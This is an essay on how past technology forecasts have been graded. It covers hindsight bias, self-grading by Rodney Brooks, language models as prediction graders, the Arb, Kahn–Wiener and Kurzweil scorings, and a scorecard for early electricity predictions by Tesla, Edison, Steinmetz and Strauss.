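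For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to recall lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance.

In a related experiment by Fischhoff, people learn how a story ended and then answer as if they didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations among 431 Brazilians, compared with 0.60 in the successful replication. The memory version, in which people recall what they had expected, matters most to forecasters who grade themselves. *Older and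 younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's recalled expectations shifted towards what had happened, even though they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable than before.

Hindsight could also bias readers who infer probabilities from old forecasts. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing documents read years later with documents read at the start of the forecast period. The later readings did not make the forecasts look more accurate. But the two sets contained different documents, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

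### Forecasters who grade themselves

Brooks's scorecard is an unusually open example of self-grading. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each prediction is dated "no earlier than", "by" or "not in my lifetime". In the first review, Brooks (2019) introduced a colour code, with green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. He also promised not to edit the original post, even to fix typos.

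Because the record is public, other people can find its mistakes. The 2019 table gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, while the mid-2026 table gives 2021. This may be a copying error, but it is a good reason to grade from an archived original. In mid-2026 Brooks also settled seven predictions before their dates arrived. He writes that events had guaranteed he was right about the two on spaceflight, but a few paragraphs later he concedes that he was too optimistic about one of them, frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026.

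He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have arrived sooner than he predicted but are not what companies promised, mainly driverless taxis with remote helpers. He has a point about the taxis, but the category can only improve his record. In another case, he relaxed a definition in a way that makes his prediction more likely to fail. He had said that truly driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now says he would also count taxis with remote helpers.

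Many of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than", and such a prediction is correct even if the event never happens. Someone who predicted that none of these events would happen would have done just as well. Brooks looks better when compared with SpaceX. The company planned to land cargo on Mars by 2022, while he said no earlier than 2026. It also planned to fly two customers around the Moon in late 2018, but within a year it had postponed the flight to 2023. Brooks had said no earlier than 2020. He says he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

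A list of predictions that the forecaster chose also leaves out surprises. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He says he did not foresee this increase, but he had made no prediction about it, so it does not count against him.

The State of AI report also grades its own predictions, and advises readers to treat its "partial" grades with suspicion. It publishes a reason for every grade, so an outsider can regrade the list.

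### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow. Arb Research needed about eight person-weeks to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov and two other science-fiction writers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to automate extracting and scoring predictions from one Asimov article, using Arb's scale of 2 for clearly right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for clearly wrong.

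OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. A later model, o1, found 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model found 15 predictions to Arb's 14. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the 70 percent agreement probably makes the model look better than it is. Ten predictions from one article are also a very small sample. Spicer did not try to grade difficulty.

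Extraction can also change a claim. In a similar prompt for predictions about AI, posted on GitHub by the user jonnyspicer, the model has to rewrite each prediction as a clear statement and choose a "reasonable" year if the text gives none. A speaker who avoided naming a date would then be graded against the year the model chose.

Models grade much better when the question is clear. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 400 short answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. Kappa was 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and the two people, and 0.95 between the two people.

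Forecasts have no answer key, so the model has to look up what happened. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro with internet access to settle their 1,499 questions, and added a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, when the copies disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the verdicts and found four errors. The sample included three questions that nobody could settle properly because the required data did not exist. The system caught one of them, and the other two were among the four errors. Gemini alone would not have rejected any of the 1,499 questions, partly because it accepted search snippets without checking that the source was allowed. Missing ungradable questions is a serious weakness for grading civilizational claims, where "cannot be graded" will often be the right answer.

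Grading student essays resembles grading vague predictions because both require judgment. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that models' agreement with human markers varied widely by model, prompt and university. Every model pulled marks towards the middle, overrating the weakest essays and underrating the strongest, and gave more weight to language than the human markers did. If models grade predictions the same way, they will give partial credit too often and favour eloquent forecasters. A model's performance on one kind of text is also a poor guide to its performance on another, so its grades need to be checked against human grades for a sample of the same collection of predictions.

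A model that learned the outcome in training cannot read an old prediction blind, but it can still do much of the searching. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 on which three copies of Gemini disagreed would take about 28 hours, but would miss any error that all three shared.

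## What earlier gradings of futurists found, and why graders disagree

Arb Research's report on three science-fiction writers is one of the few large records of how old predictions turned out. Others have graded predictions from a 1967 book about the year 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. The results vary widely even for Kurzweil alone, whose published hit rates range from 3 to 86 percent, so much of the variation must come from the grading.

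### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb's report in 2022. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. One reader objected that this choice might still favor accurate writers, because those whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have become classics.

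Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions that had something to do with technology. It left the fiction out. Arb and its contractors then marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if they count as misses |
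|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 percent | 40 percent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 percent | 28 percent |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke solid but less striking, and Heinlein bad. Heinlein contradicted himself by predicting in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure, so one prediction had to be right and the other wrong.

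Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Among predictions rated 4 or 5, excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did better on these difficult predictions than on the whole set. They may have been especially good at bold predictions, but "prescient" describes predictions that came true, so the raters' knowledge of the outcomes may have affected the difficulty ratings too.

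Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up Arb's findings by saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the exercise in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* and thought the method reasonable enough that he did not need to repeat it.

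Each expert rated every forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast rated "Okay" by seven experts and "Oops" by one averages 2.25 and fails. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest-rated. The panel agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

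Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of them to happen. He cites as support a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That puts the second list at 17 to 83 percent, so everything on the first list should have been above 83 percent.

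If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their 100 forecasts a 90 percent chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65 percent, which gives a score of 0.29. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, but their list was not obviously bad, since it was ambitious and nearly half of it came true.

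### Seven grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Of the 147, he called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong then divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the votes of nine volunteers and of a separate group recruited through Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The writer Dan Luu later reanalysed those votes and also graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

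| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | "Correct" or "essentially correct" | 86 percent |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | The same, split into 172 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 42 percent |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 30 percent |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 24 percent |
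| The same 34 | The same 105 | Votes of "true" only | 12 percent |
| Luu, using their votes | The same 105 | Average vote rounds to "true" | 3 percent |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, for various years | True as written | 7 percent |

The first three rows cover the same pages of the same book, so neither the choice of predictions nor the time horizon can explain the gap between 86 percent and 30 percent.

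Some of the gap comes from how Kurzweil reads his own wording. He counts his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also allows himself extra time, arguing that the book made predictions for decades rather than single years, so he counts a prediction as essentially correct if it seemed a few years from coming true in 2010.

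He is right about some of his critics, though. One marked him wrong for predicting displays that project images directly onto the eye, but such displays existed in 2009, and he had not said that many people would own one. Volunteers can also be wrong about the facts. One of Arb's researchers described repeatedly smirking at a claim from the 1950s before realizing that it had come true under another name. Such mistakes make a forecaster look worse than he was.

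How a grader divides up the text can also change the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two predictions. One volunteer says in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that he marked the first false and the second true, and that the second now seemed trivial to him. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction would have recorded a miss instead of one hit and one miss.

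Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Other futurists also score well when they grade themselves. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines judged 66 percent of his own team's forecasts correct and another 22 percent essentially correct, and he called Kurzweil's score essentially sound. No independent grader of a futurist's full list reported figures close to these.

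### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work, so he looked for forecasters whose deadlines had passed, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate the percentage that were right: Kurzweil (7 percent), the physicist Michio Kaku (3 percent) and the business writer Patrick Dixon (10 percent). Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to score. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions that were due, and Luu found none that were right.

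Luu concluded from this that futurists have a poor record. Karnofsky, looking mainly at Arb's figures, had earlier called the record "fine", and Luu accused him of rounding up at every step.

Some of the difference between Karnofsky's and Luu's results is probably a real difference between the forecasters they graded. Karnofsky's three were novelists who wrote nonfiction on the side, while Luu's were mostly people known for grand visions of the future. Neither man chose his main sample for its accuracy. Luu accepts that the novelists still score significantly higher than his futurists when near misses count as misses.

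Vague predictions account for more of the disagreement. Arb marked as right a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". It also marked as right a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Luu would have scored neither, because no outcome could have made them wrong. He also objects to giving credit for predictions that an existing trend will become somewhat more important.

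Leaving out vague claims can lower a hit rate a lot. Suppose a book contains 60 vague predictions and 40 precise ones, and a lenient grader finds 35 of the vague ones and 5 of the precise ones right. The lenient grader reports a hit rate of 40 percent, while a grader who drops the vague predictions reports 12.5 percent, even though the two agree on every precise one. Arb acknowledged that the predictions it graded were usually very vague and that almost none had the form "by year X, technology Y will pass on metric Z". Luu objects that Karnofsky used the resulting percentages to defend modern forecasts, which are much more precise.

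Graders also differ over how much of a prediction has to come true. Karnofsky leaves Arb's ambiguous and near-miss predictions out of his percentages. Luu also leaves out the ambiguous ones but counts a near miss as a miss. Arb put both kinds in one category, which contains 69 predictions for the three writers together. The published totals therefore give only a range for Luu's method, from 37 percent correct if all 69 were near misses to 44 percent if none were. The choice of method changes the result here by at most about 7 percentage points, which is less than the argument about it suggests.

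How the votes are combined matters much more for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Karnofsky wrote that 52 percent of them were flatly false, but Luu correctly points out that this is a share of votes, not of predictions. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction (1 for true, 5 for false) and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, since a few dissenters are enough to keep a prediction out of the top or bottom group. Only 32 predictions, or 30 percent, averaged 4.5 or worse. Someone could quote the 3 percent rated true to make Kurzweil look hopeless, or the 30 percent rated false to make him look better than Karnofsky did.

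Luu also argues that the totals mean little because volunteers could skip predictions. This is a fair criticism of the 2009 exercise, which had only about three votes per statement. It applies less to the 2019 exercise, in which 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105 statements and supplied about four-fifths of the votes.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a good score. Karnofsky says there is no clear benchmark, and he judged by reading the predictions and asking how surprising they were. He mentions two other studies of forecasts, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, and says such numbers are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can get a perfect score by being cautious enough. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic.

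Luu compared the futurists with people who understood their subject in depth, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, whose 2004 predictions about computing he scored 4.5 out of 9. But Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a decent record, and most of those predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Yegge's result shows that a 50 percent score is possible under strict grading, but it provides little evidence of what to expect from 30-year forecasts.

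Luu makes a better argument about difficulty, based on a sample in which Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the dull ones, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used or that the economy would not collapse. People often excuse his misses because he made bold predictions, but bold predictions deserve extra credit only when they come true.

A real benchmark would need forecasts that other people made at the time, and nobody collected them. One commenter on Armstrong's results had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, and remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. The commenter thought the copy might still be at home, and its notes would be a small control group.

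The two men also needed the record for different purposes. Karnofsky wanted to know whether to dismiss forecasts about advanced AI out of hand. He writes that they might be like Asimov's, with a hit rate of about 50 percent on hard questions, or like Heinlein's, which he considers basically worthless. For him, that is enough to take them seriously. If the two possibilities are equally likely, Arb's figures for difficult predictions imply about a 27 percent chance that such a forecast is right. Someone could reasonably prepare for an enormous change at those odds while still expecting the forecast to be wrong.

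Karnofsky adds that today's AI forecasters work much harder than the novelists did, with long reports, expert surveys and training in calibration. Luu replies that effort does not help if the crucial input is a guess. In one Open Philanthropy model, the chance of AI that transforms the world ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how fast computing gets cheaper, and Luu thinks the estimate of that rate had little support.

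Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly under every rule anyone applied, so "fine" is too generous a verdict for them. On the evidence, "poor" is too harsh for Asimov and Clarke, unless a large share of their hits were, like the ones Luu quotes, claims that could not have been wrong. Checking this would require removing all such claims and regrading the whole set.

### Heinlein's prediction of space travel

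In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's article objected that Heinlein was writing eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and that space travel had come much sooner than 1999.

Arb's data collector replied by citing the context. Just before the prediction, Heinlein has a couple discuss their Aunt Jane, who has gone to live on the Moon and wants them to visit. The husband tells his wife that when she is that old and frail, she will go to the Moon too and like it. The collector concluded that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The reader then found the passage in a book at home and agreed that it considerably supported this interpretation, though Heinlein could still have argued that his words covered any space travel.

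| What "space travel" means | First happened | Years after 1949 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite in orbit | 1957 | 8 | Right |
| A person in space | 1961 | 12 | Right |
| People on the Moon | 1969 | 20 | Right |
| A tourist who pays for the trip | 2001 | 52 | Wrong, narrowly |
| Old people retiring to the Moon | Not by December 2026 | At least 77 | Wrong |

The context makes the last reading the most plausible, so Arb's grade is defensible. But a single "wrong" omits that Heinlein was right about the technology when prominent scientists were wrong. Britain's Astronomer Royal, for example, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The five-part scorecard can record both what Heinlein got right and what he got wrong. Capability gets a "yes", adoption and social consequence get a "no", and measured effect stays blank because he named no statistic. For timing, human spaceflight took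 12 of the 50 years he allowed, while retirement on the Moon has a lateness factor of at least 1.5.

Changing this one grade would raise Heinlein's hit rate only from 32 to 33 percent, but the same argument comes up repeatedly in his list. The reader also challenged Arb for marking as right the prediction that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb changed the grade to "ambiguous" and offered the reader $10, but the reader thought the grade should have been "wrong". Karnofsky's formula leaves ambiguous predictions out of the count, whereas a "wrong" grade would have lowered the score.

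Another line in the list reads "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb's collector took this to mean trips that ordinary customers could buy, which are not yet available. The novelist John C. Wright defended Heinlein's list in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* (2007) against a critic who had called it laughably inaccurate. He took the same line to mean that the only obstacle was money, not technology, and judged it accurate.

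Wright was a sympathetic grader, and he used a generous test, which was whether someone who had predicted the opposite would now look absurd. He still gave the first eight predictions one A, one B, two Cs and four Ds, on a scale where D meant a clear miss.

### What holds whoever does the grading

Arb sorted its predictions into those about what technology could do and those about its interaction with the economy or with culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives these hit rates, without the ambiguous cases:

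| Writer | What technology can do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73 percent) | 12 of 37 (32 percent) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51 percent) | 44 of 110 (40 percent) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41 percent) | 5 of 26 (19 percent) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51 percent) | 61 of 173 (35 percent) |

All three writers were better at predicting the technology than its consequences. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss lowers the combined figures to 42 and 31 percent but does not change their order. Muehlhauser had formed the same impression from reading old forecasts. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he writes that futurists tend to be far more accurate than educated opinion of their time about what will be feasible, but are often too optimistic about dates. He thinks they show little ability to foresee long-term social effects or to predict which working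 inventions will sell.

The two Kurzweil predictions for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate were that a human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would be. These social predictions are only an apparent exception, because both were predictions that an existing problem would continue, which is easier to get right than a new way of life. All five predictions that every volunteer called false involved virtual reality or lifelike projections of people, including the claim that an artificial sense of touch would be "fully convincing".

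Hit rates also vary by field. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields, and his panel judged about 80 percent of those on computers and communications correct, but less than half in every other field. Most of Kurzweil's failures also concern computing, so Albright's results don't show that computing is easy to predict. Kahn and Wiener said that businesses would use computers everywhere, while Kurzweil said what the machines would be made of and how people would wear them, which gave his predictions more ways to fail.

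There is less evidence on how time horizons affect accuracy. Kurzweil's share of "true" and "weakly true" votes fell from 42 percent for his ten-year predictions to 24 percent for his twenty-year ones. Different volunteers graded the two sets, and the later predictions were bolder, so the longer horizon alone may not explain the drop. Arb's figures cannot settle the question because most of the predictions in its data had no date, and it generally assigned these the average horizon of the same person's dated predictions.

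Some of Kurzweil's misses may just be early. Armstrong suggests grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expected. One of his predictions has slipped faster than that. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 his date was 2029, so the deadline had slipped 18 years in 15 years.

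## Grading the predictions about electricity

Predictions about electricity have had much longer to come true than Kurzweil's, and US agencies recorded how quickly factories and homes adopted it, so there is less to argue about when grading them.

### Six predictions

Nikola Tesla, whose motor designs helped alternating current spread, published a 36-page essay on "increasing human energy" in *The Century Magazine* in June 1900. He expected to send power over great distances without wires. *Tesla on Talking with Neighboring Planets* (1900), a newspaper report from that month on the website Tesla Universe, quotes him admitting that he had not yet sent "a considerable amount of energy" this way, though he thought small models had proved the system practical. *Science and Fiction* (1900), a hostile review on the same site, called the essay a eulogy of inventions "which he expects to make".

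In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn predicted that factories would soon give even very small machines their own electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), a history of factory power, quotes him as "perfectly confident."

Thomas Edison told the *New York American* in July 1907 that he expected to live to see a way to make electricity directly from coal, without boilers or dynamos. Once this happened, he said in the excerpts in the Iowa Department of Cultural Affairs' *Thomas Edison Prophesies* (1907), all trains would be electric, horses would disappear from the streets, and electric light would be cheap enough for "the humblest tenement dweller". In 1910 he told *The Independent* that the factories of the future would have no manual labour, only superintendents watching machines, and that people would work eight hours a day. The *Timaru Herald* reprinted his remarks that May, and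 the page is in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

In 1921, Charles Steinmetz, chief consulting engineer of General Electric, described the year 2021 in a Massachusetts newspaper article that Gizmodo quotes at length. He expected thermostats that heat and cool the house, ovens that turn themselves off, concerts by wire or radio, and cheap electric cars that charge in the cellar. He also thought electricity would be so cheap that "it will not pay to have meters installed".

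Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made that last prediction famous in 1954, when he told science writers that "our children" would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

The list leaves out two well-known predictions. Edison supposedly said that electricity would become so cheap that only the rich would burn candles, but that wording has no known source from his time. Steinmetz's forecast of a four-hour working day survives mostly in other people's accounts, such as a 1923 critic's warning, quoted by the NZ Herald, that "revolution would follow". Without Steinmetz's exact words and deadline, a grader can compare the forecast with the record but can't score it. The remaining six predictions were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a hit rate for the electrical industry.

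### What happened

*Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Atack and Bateman, lists the horsepower of factory equipment from 1869 to 1962. The table below shows the share supplied by electric motors, calculated from these figures, alongside federal figures for homes with electricity.

| Year | Factory power from electric motors (percent) | All homes with electricity (percent) | Farm homes with electricity (percent) |
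|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5 | – | – |
| 1909 | 25 | 8 (in 1907) | – |
| 1919–20 | 55 | 35 | 2 |
| 1929–30 | 82 | 68 | 10 |
| 1939–40 | 90 | 79 | 33 |
| 1950 | 85 (in 1954) | 94 | 78 |

Devine's shares for factories are slightly lower, at 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929, because he measures total power differently. The homes column does not show the wide gap between town and country. According to IEEE REACH (2018), a set of teaching materials on the history of engineering, almost every city home had electric light by the 1940 census, while more than a fifth of all US homes still relied on kerosene or gasoline lamps. Power companies had little reason to run miles of wire to a single farm, and most farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s.

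Electricity became much cheaper until about 1970. Power Magazine cites an estimate by The Economist that its real price in the United States fell by 6 percent a year between 1890 and 1920. In the table below, the figures from 1960 to 2011 come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011*. The first and last rows are rough conversions using consumer prices. The last row is based on the price of 19.7 cents that US Inflation Calculator reports for July 2026.

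| Year | Price to US households (2005 cents per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | nearly 400 |
| 1960 | 14.0 |
| 1970 | 9.0 |
| 1983 | 12.5 |
| 2000 | 9.3 |
| 2011 | 10.4 |
| July 2026 | about 12 |

Light became cheaper still, as Nordhaus found, because lamps improved as well as power stations.

Working hours fell much less than prices. The average week in US manufacturing was about 51 hours in 1909, 44 in 1929 and 40 in 1950, and it has hardly changed since. Five eight-hour days make 40 hours, so Edison was right about the length of the day. Steinmetz's four-hour day would mean a week of 20 to 24 hours. Since 1923 the factory week has shortened by at most about a quarter of the amount needed to reach that. Steinmetz was a socialist, and in Washington Socialist's *World's Greatest Electrical Engineer Talks on Socialism and Its Aims* (1914) he discussed long hours and drudgery as faults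 of capitalism. If he thought the four-hour day required socialism as well as electricity, the United States never met the conditions of his forecast.

### The scorecard

A dash means that the speaker made no prediction of that kind.

| Prediction | Capability | Adoption | Measured effect | Social consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 1900: large amounts of power sent without wires | No | No | – | – | No deadline; not by December 2026 |
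| Dunn, 1904: a motor for every machine, "soon" | Yes | Yes | – | – | Roughly 20 years |
| Edison, 1907: electricity directly from coal, then electric homes and trains | No | Partly | No | Partly | Coal process has a lateness factor of at least 4.9 |
| Edison, 1910: no manual labour in factories, eight-hour day | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Eight-hour day took about 30 years to become standard |
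| Steinmetz, 1921: automatic electric homes and no meters by 2021 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Most appliances early; end of meters five years overdue |
| Strauss, 1954: atomic power "too cheap to meter" | Partly | No | No | – | Not after 72 years |

Edison's 1907 prediction is the hardest to grade. The coal process had 24 years to arrive before he died in 1931, and 119 years after the prediction, no power company uses such a process. Strictly speaking, the rest of the prediction is untested, because he said the trains and cheap light would follow from that process. But he treated the process as a near certainty, and a reader in 1907 would have expected electric light in every home. The table therefore grades the consequences as if he had predicted them outright. This raises his grade on light and lowers it on ships, which he thought would run on electricity and cross the Atlantic in three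 days.

He also expected the new process to yield ten times as much energy from coal. Ordinary steam plants made part of that gain without it. Between 1902 and 1932, the average US power station cut the fuel it burned per kilowatt-hour by a factor of 4.5. That is less than half the predicted tenfold gain, even though the period includes the five years before he spoke, so the grade for measured effect is "no". According to Click Americana's *Thomas Edison says electricity will cure everything* (1914), he was still predicting electricity directly from coal in 1914 and had added that medicine would be electricity's most beneficial use.

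The grade for Edison's prediction about trains depends on what counts as electric. Most US freight locomotives have electric motors on their axles, but a diesel engine on board generates the current. Edison described power plants at the mines sending electricity across the country by wire. By that standard, he was right about nearly all Swiss track but wrong about nearly all American track. He made a looser claim in a 1911 interview about the world of 2011. CBS News summarizes it as electricity replacing steam on the railways, which a lenient grader could mark correct.

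The horses did leave the streets, but mainly because of gasoline vehicles, so Edison gets credit for predicting the change but not its cause. His prediction of an eight-hour day has the same problem, since much of that change came from unions and the federal law that made 40 hours the standard week in 1940.

Edison also said in his 1910 interview that in 200 years an ordinary labourer would live as well as a man with £40,000 a year did then, a prediction not due until 2110. That income was about $195,000, or 390 times the roughly $500 an American labourer earned. Reaching it in two centuries takes growth of 3 percent a year. At the usual 2 percent, labourers in 2110 would be about 52 times as rich as those in 1910.

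Tesla deserves some credit that the table does not give him. *Tesla on Energy* (1900, also on Tesla Universe) quotes him calling cheap nitrogen compounds the key to "the all-important food problem". He was right about that. In 1913, factories began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed billions of people. But the process that succeeded used chemistry, heat and pressure rather than the electrical discharges Tesla had in mind.

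### Why electricity still has a meter

Steinmetz had a reasonable basis for his prediction about meters. If the price had kept falling by 6 percent a year from 1921, it would have been about one five-hundredth of its 1921 level by 2021. At that price, sending someone to read a meter might well have cost more than the electricity. But the price stopped falling around 1970, and households began using far more power than in his day. In 2024, 126.5 million of 132.7 million US households reported paying for electricity, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and 30.6 million of them paid at least $250 a month. So the prediction fails even if "too cheap to meter" only means that people would stop worrying about the cost.

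The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* traces the claim by Strauss's defenders that he had nuclear fusion (joining atoms) in mind, rather than the fission (splitting atoms) used in existing plants, and couldn't say so because fusion research was secret. The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, found no evidence for this reading in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he said that unmetered electricity might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a "very" long-range prospect.

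The prediction is better read as being about fission, but reading it as about fusion would hardly change the grade. Fusion still doesn't power anyone's home, and a child born in 1954 is now about 72.

People who sold electricity doubted Strauss's prediction at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power plants and wires. Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself and not for the commission, and neither the commission nor the industry shared his optimism. A grader who attributed his forecast to "the nuclear industry" would blame the industry for a prediction that much of it had rejected.

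### Why factories waited forty years for the gains

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous with a short paper that used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. His account, with the engineering detail that Devine had published seven years earlier, goes like this:

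1. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the factory ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and by various estimates they used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.
2. From 1883, some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system.
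3. In the 1890s, new factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was worth less than 1 percent of the total.
4. Finally, owners gave each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. They could now arrange machines in the order of the work, build on one floor, run cranes overhead and add a new wing without stopping production. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machines, workers and floor space.

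The large gains came from the new layout, and owners were slow to scrap old buildings that still worked. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Most machine tools came with pulleys for belts until toolmakers redesigned them. Cheap power from utilities spread only after about 1914.

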